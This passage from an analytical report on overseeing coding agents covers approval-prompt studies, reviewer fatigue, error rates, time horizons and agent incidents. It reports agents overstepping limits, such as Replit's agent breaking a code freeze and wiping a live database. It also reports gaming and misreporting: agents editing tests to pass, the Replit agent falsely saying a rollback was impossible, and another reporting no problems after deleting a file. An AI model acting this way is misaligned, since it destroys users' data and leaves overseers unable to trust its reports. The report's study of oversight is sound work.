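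| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% to 76%, a large gain for a change of display. Most of the gain came from giving people the information at all. Stating the consequence added about 8 points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse, so this further gain may not be real. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the consequence display did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 with each.

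The better display catches 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests but takes 17 seconds longer per request. The rarer unsafe requests are, the more time a missed one must waste to justify the extra time. That threshold is about two minutes when half of all requests are unsafe, as in the study, and more than 15 hours when one in 1,000 is. At the lower rate, people would also refuse roughly 190 more safe requests for each extra unsafe one they caught.

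That calculation assumes that people would behave the same way when unsafe requests are rare. They would probably refuse fewer requests, both safe and unsafe. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how often violations occur. For now, the detailed display makes most sense for the few requests that a rule or an automatic reviewer has already flagged as doubtful.

### Can more prompts make an agent less safe?

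*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by Emre Turan, uses a simulation to argue that extra checks can wear out a person's attention. Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent, 42 as safe and 83 as needing approval or a block. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions above a chosen threshold went to a reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching a capacity of *C* reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of judging an action correctly by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the reviewer has a 90% chance of being right at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

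A high threshold lets dangerous actions run unseen, while a low one overloads the reviewer. Safety was best somewhere between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and a peak below full review follows fairly directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer never recovers with rest, and two thirds of the actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The study's other reviewers were language models playing three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance), and they agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan says the result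 is a reason to run a human study, not a substitute for one.

For a rough estimate, suppose a session has 100 actions, one of them dangerous, and that people catch dangerous actions at the rates Anthropic measured: 17% in their first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If they review every action, they have an 11% chance of catching the dangerous one. If a filter shows them only 20 actions, their chance is 17% if the dangerous action is among them. The filter therefore helps if it includes the dangerous action more than about 65% of the time, which seems achievable.

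This assumes that answering prompts caused the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Even then, a perfect filter would leave the person missing 83% of the dangerous actions, so there is little to gain. In Turan's simulation, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, so protecting their attention helps a lot. If fresh people catch only 17%, cutting the number of prompts saves them time but doesn't make them a good safeguard.

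### What a low catch rate does to the schedule

For a dangerous action that happens once, the value of a stop under the one-stop rule is proportional to the catch rate *h*, so a stop is worth a twentieth as much with a reviewer who catches 5% of mistakes as with one who catches them all.

An error that stays in the work, such as storing only the number of likes, gives the person another chance at every later check-in. If each check has an independent chance *h* of finding it, the version of the square-root rule that allows for missed errors applies. With *c*, λ and *w* as before, the cost per step is

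*c*/*k* + λ*wk*(1/*h* − 1/2),

which is lowest at

*k* = √(*c*/(λ*w*(1/*h* − 1/2))).

The table compares the two cases. The middle column assumes one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a prompt takes five seconds. The last column assumes the agent gets 1% of steps wrong. It uses the earlier figures of 10 seconds for a check-in and 13 seconds per step to diagnose and redo the work.

| Catch rate | One-time danger: loss above which a prompt pays | Lasting error: best interval between check-ins |
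|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 hours | 12.4 steps |
| 50% | 2.8 hours | 7.2 steps |
| 17% | 8.2 hours | 3.8 steps |
| 13.6% | 10.2 hours | 3.4 steps |
| 5% | 27.8 hours | 2.0 steps |

When a reviewer catches a small but steady share of errors, the agent should check in more often if those errors persist. Even on the best schedule, though, checks and errors together take about 10 seconds per step with a reviewer who catches 5% of errors, compared with 1.6 seconds with one who catches them all.

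These figures come from a formula, and the last column depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose half of all errors are in code the reviewer doesn't understand, and the reviewer misses all of those but catches all the others. The average catch rate is 50%, so the formula gives an interval of 7 steps between checks. But more frequent checks won't catch the errors the reviewer can't see, and the best interval for the rest is about 17.5 steps. Two reviewers with the same measured catch rate can therefore need very different schedules.

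Fatigue is also a reason to check less often. Someone who measured a catch rate of 5% late in a long session and put it into the formula would check every 2 steps. In a 200-step job that makes 100 check-ins, which might be why the rate is so low. If the rate is 17% for the first 50 check-ins and 5% afterwards, checking every 2 steps takes about 8.2 seconds per step. Checking every 4 steps takes about 5.3 seconds, because the job then has only 50 check-ins, all at the 17% rate. These rates come from permission prompts, and nobody knows whether attention to larger check-ins falls in the same way.

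### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would repeat Anthropic's with developers working on their own projects for several weeks. Researchers would occasionally replace a real request with a harmful one that would never run, and count how often people refused it. They would need to assign the number of requests at random to separate the effect of fatigue from differences between careful and careless people. Wu and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis for future work, that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

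If each developer in the study saw one planted command, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 17% to 5%. Measuring how well people catch rare dangers takes longer, because the planted commands have to stay rare or people will start looking for them.

The same study could also plant errors in plans and finished changes, to measure the catch rate for all three kinds of check-in. Showing some people the same error twice would test whether the second look is independent of the first. The researchers would also have to count how often people refused good work, and run an automatic reviewer on every request for comparison. If developers caught most dangerous commands when they saw only a few requests a day, it would make sense to keep human approval but ask for it less often. If they still caught only about one in six, approval prompts would be a poor safeguard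 at any frequency, and protection would have to come from sandboxes, fixed rules and automatic reviewers.

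## How errors build up over a long run and what they cost

A person who rarely catches an agent's mistakes can still leave it alone if it makes very few or corrects its own. People who favour long runs expect better agents to do both, but those who favour short steps reply that even rare errors add up over enough steps.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose every step of a job must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*ⁿ:

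| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that makes errors a tenth as often can run about ten times as long with the same chance of making none. Under the square-root rule, the best interval between checks grows only about threefold, because that rule balances errors against the effort of checking instead of holding the chance of failure fixed.

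Gorman argues that going from 90% to 99% reliability is a tenfold improvement, and that each further factor of ten is as hard as the last. He calculates a step's reliability as *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*, where *C* is the chance that the model makes no error and *P* is the chance that something catches an error before it spreads. With *C* at 99% and *P* at 90%, the step is 99.9% reliable, and a 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 37% if nothing catches errors. Gorman doubts that most teams could ever reach 99.9%. But a test, a person or the agent itself can catch an error, and much of the disagreement about long runs is about how many of its own errors the agent can catch.

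The plain formula works well when an agent gets no feedback. In Zhao, Guo and colleagues' test of 16-step arithmetic chains, the error rate was 4.9% per step, so the formula predicts that 45% of chains would be correct. In fact, 51 of 100 were, a difference well within the range of chance. Coding is different because an agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong while it can still fix it.

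### What a time horizon measures

Per-step reliability is hard to measure in real work, where it is often unclear which steps were wrong. METR measures whole tasks instead. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and runs an agent on the same tasks, usually six times each. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

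This is not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people are new to each project, so a developer who knew the code would probably finish sooner.

Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's risk report of May 2026, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gave the best public models about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models could probably manage 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

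That month METR also warned that its tasks can't give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them; the times for the rest were estimates.

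The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. However, a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, length barely affects difficulty for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

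### From half the time to 99%

Few people would leave an agent alone with work that matters if it fails half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a way to get from the 50% horizon to a stricter one. He found that a very simple model fitted METR's data well, in which the agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

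0.5^(*t*/*T*).

Setting the success probability to 0.99 gives *t* = *T*/69. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than about 9 minutes. The agent itself might need a minute or two.

Current data don't fit that model very well. A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's figures of 1.5 and 12 hours make it an eighth. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a second parameter, *k*, that lets the failure rate change with the length of the task:

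0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to drop the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

The change makes long tasks look better and short ones worse. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon:

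| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Length completed 80% of the time | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Length completed 99% of the time | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row is the least certain. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but when Ord compared the two, METR's gave a 99% horizon 20 times as long. That would turn 31 seconds into about ten minutes. The result also depends on the estimates used. The formula that METR (2026) published in March, combined with the eightfold gap between its two horizons in May, gives a 99% horizon of about 37 seconds.

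METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. So the 9-minute figure is no longer a good estimate, and the true figure may well be lower. Ord's broader point still holds. An agent can have a horizon of many hours and still fail short tasks so often that people have to keep checking them.

### Whether agents repair their own errors

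Hamilton reads the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. If so, it would be a good argument for long runs, because an agent that had gone an hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the next hour than in the first.

But METR's data record whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern without any self-correction. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The average failure rate starts at 5.5% per minute and falls to about 1.5% after 30 minutes because nearly all the runs still going are on the easier tasks, not because the agent has improved.

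Some evidence suggests that the risk of failure per minute varies between tasks of similar length. METR gave GPT-5 six attempts at each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length carried the same risk per minute, fewer than one in ten should have had the same result on all six attempts. Knowing what kind of task an agent has is therefore probably more useful than knowing how long it has been running.

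More direct evidence comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They built a file system, YoloFS, that lists the files each command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job.

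The test had only eleven tasks, and the researchers designed both the tasks and the system. Still, the result suggests that agents can repair damage they can see, though in real cases they often can't see it. Zhong and colleagues also collected public reports of agents damaging files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent erased a file and, just afterwards, reported that no problems had occurred.

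The failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied are more discouraging, since restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only about a third of them. But a sample of failures leaves out every run in which the agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed, so it can't show how often agents recover. The overnight runs described earlier can't show this either, because users mostly reported the ones that worked.

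### Mistakes that pass the tests

Agents are best at repairing errors that their environment reveals. In the like button example, a test failed and the agent fixed the page without help. If the agent had stored only the number of likes, no test would have failed, because it would have written the tests and the page from the same misunderstanding.

Better self-correction therefore changes which mistakes are left. In an invented example, 1% of steps contain an error that tests would reveal and 0.1% contain an error of intent. With no repairs, a 100-step job is free of errors 33% of the time. If the agent fixes 95% of the errors that tests reveal but no errors of intent, the figure rises to 86%, and errors of intent grow from about a tenth of all errors to two thirds of those that remain. Fixing every error that tests reveal would raise the figure only to 90%.

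Agents make more of these errors in real work than on benchmarks. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

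*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives September's best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios are shaky because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But OpenAI's 12 minutes is also only about an eighth of the 1.5 hours that METR gave for public models in the spring.

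An agent can also pass the tests by cheating. Some agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports changed the tests instead of fixing the code. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved evaluation tasks by finding information they wouldn't have had in real use. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The rate may differ in ordinary work, but a result that passes its tests can still need a review at the end.

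The agent's own account is a poor substitute for that review. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly went against what their users intended. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its limits and acted deceptively.

### What agents have destroyed

At the same error rate, an agent can be left to act alone for a long time or only very briefly, depending on what an error destroys. The most systematic evidence on this comes from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about 13 coding agents. Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm.

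In the 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack, the most common result was overwritten or corrupted files (44%), followed by deleted files (39%) and leaked secrets such as passwords (17%). In 42% of the cases, the damage extended beyond the project folder. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is also the standard shorthand for that folder and the command didn't mark it as a file name.

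Where the outcome was known, recovery divided the cases fairly evenly:

| Could the user recover? | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, easily | 31% |
| Yes, with substantial effort | 29% |
| Only in part | 17% |
| No | 23% |

Auto-approve played a part in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), and an uninformative approval prompt in 31 (11%). For example, a prompt to run a setup script may show only the script's name, while the harmful command is inside it. Rules that get in the way can also lead people to turn off protections. One person using Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

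The 28% doesn't establish that auto-approve makes damage more likely. Claude Code users ran about 20% to 40% of their sessions with auto-approve on, depending on their experience, so a similar share of damage reports might mention it even if it had no effect. The samples also cover different products and periods, and some people who reported damage may not have mentioned their settings.

People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute, so permanent losses probably make up a larger share of the reports than of accidents in general. The study is good evidence of what can go wrong but poor evidence of how often, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions took place for each report.

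### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his posts on X, the agent got empty results from a database query, then ran a command that wiped the live data. The lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

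When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked and violated his instructions. It also told him he couldn't roll the database back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked.

The agent's wrong answer could easily have done more harm than the deletion. Someone who believed it would have started rebuilding the records by hand, and might have overwritten the copy that could have restored them. A review at the end of the run would have come too late to prevent the deletion, but because a copy existed, the loss was hours of work rather than months.

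Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating each project's development database from its live one, so that an agent working on the code would reach only the development copy. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is the stronger protection because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

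### Making mistakes reversible

Developers can lower *L* in the one-stop rule by backing up data, without making the agent more reliable. Suppose one command in 1,000 is destructive, the reviewer catches half of the destructive commands, and a stop takes ten seconds. If rebuilding the data would take someone 40 hours, a stop saves 72 seconds on average and is worth making. If a backup could restore everything in five minutes, a stop saves only 0.15 seconds on average, so the agent should carry on.

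Each way of undoing an agent's work has gaps:

| Method | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, such as Git | Returns tracked files to a saved version | Unsaved work, files outside the project, and files that the user has told Git to ignore |
| Snapshots | Return a whole folder or disk to an earlier moment | Anything outside the snapshot; a rollback may also erase the user's own recent work |
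| Staging | Holds the agent's changes apart until a person accepts them | Effects outside the staged files, such as an email |
| Gradual release | Gives new software to a few users first | Faults that nobody notices before the release widens |

Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete, so a backup is much safer where the agent has no permission to change it. People also have to keep old copies long enough, because newer ones might contain the same damage by the time someone notices it. In 10% of the reports that Zhong and colleagues could classify, the user didn't notice the harm until later.

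YoloFS combines staging with a snapshot after each command. The agent works as usual, but its changes don't reach the real files until the person reviews and accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. The person decides by reviewing a list of changed files instead of interpreting a command, but that list can be very long after a long run.

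Gradual release does the same for software already in use. If a faulty version goes to 1% of users first, and someone notices the fault before it spreads, the damage is roughly a hundredth of what a full release would have caused. That damage is still serious if the fault sends each affected user's data to a stranger.

Some actions can't be undone. Changing a leaked password, for example, doesn't take back any information someone has already seen by using it. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files, although it lets the agent change other files freely.

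Irreversible actions seem to be rare. If Anthropic's estimate of 0.8% is right, an agent that stopped before each one, such as an email to a customer, would stop once every 125 actions on average. However, a model classified the actions, and it couldn't see the backups that often determine whether a deletion is reversible. The rate also varies widely between jobs. An agent that edits code may go for days without an irreversible action, while one that answers customers takes one with every reply.

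### Measurements that are missing

To find out whether better agents make long runs safe, researchers would need to record when each error occurred, whether the agent noticed it, and whether the repair worked. They would also need to include successful runs as well as failures, and compare later steps with earlier ones on the same task. If the chance of an unrepaired error fell as a run went on, even for tasks of equal difficulty, that would be evidence for giving agents more autonomy partway through a run.

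Estimating the 99% horizon mostly requires more data. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent tasks, nearly seven times as many as METR had in January. For failure rates around 0.01%, Hamilton estimates that telling the competing curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

People who know what the user wanted would also have to review a random sample of results that passed the tests, because automatic scoring can't count the errors it misses. To measure losses, a company that runs coding agents could count destructive actions across all its sessions and record the permission setting, the number of steps and what the user recovered. Someone deciding how far an agent should act before returning control could then replace the guesses for *e* and *L* with values measured for their own kind of work.
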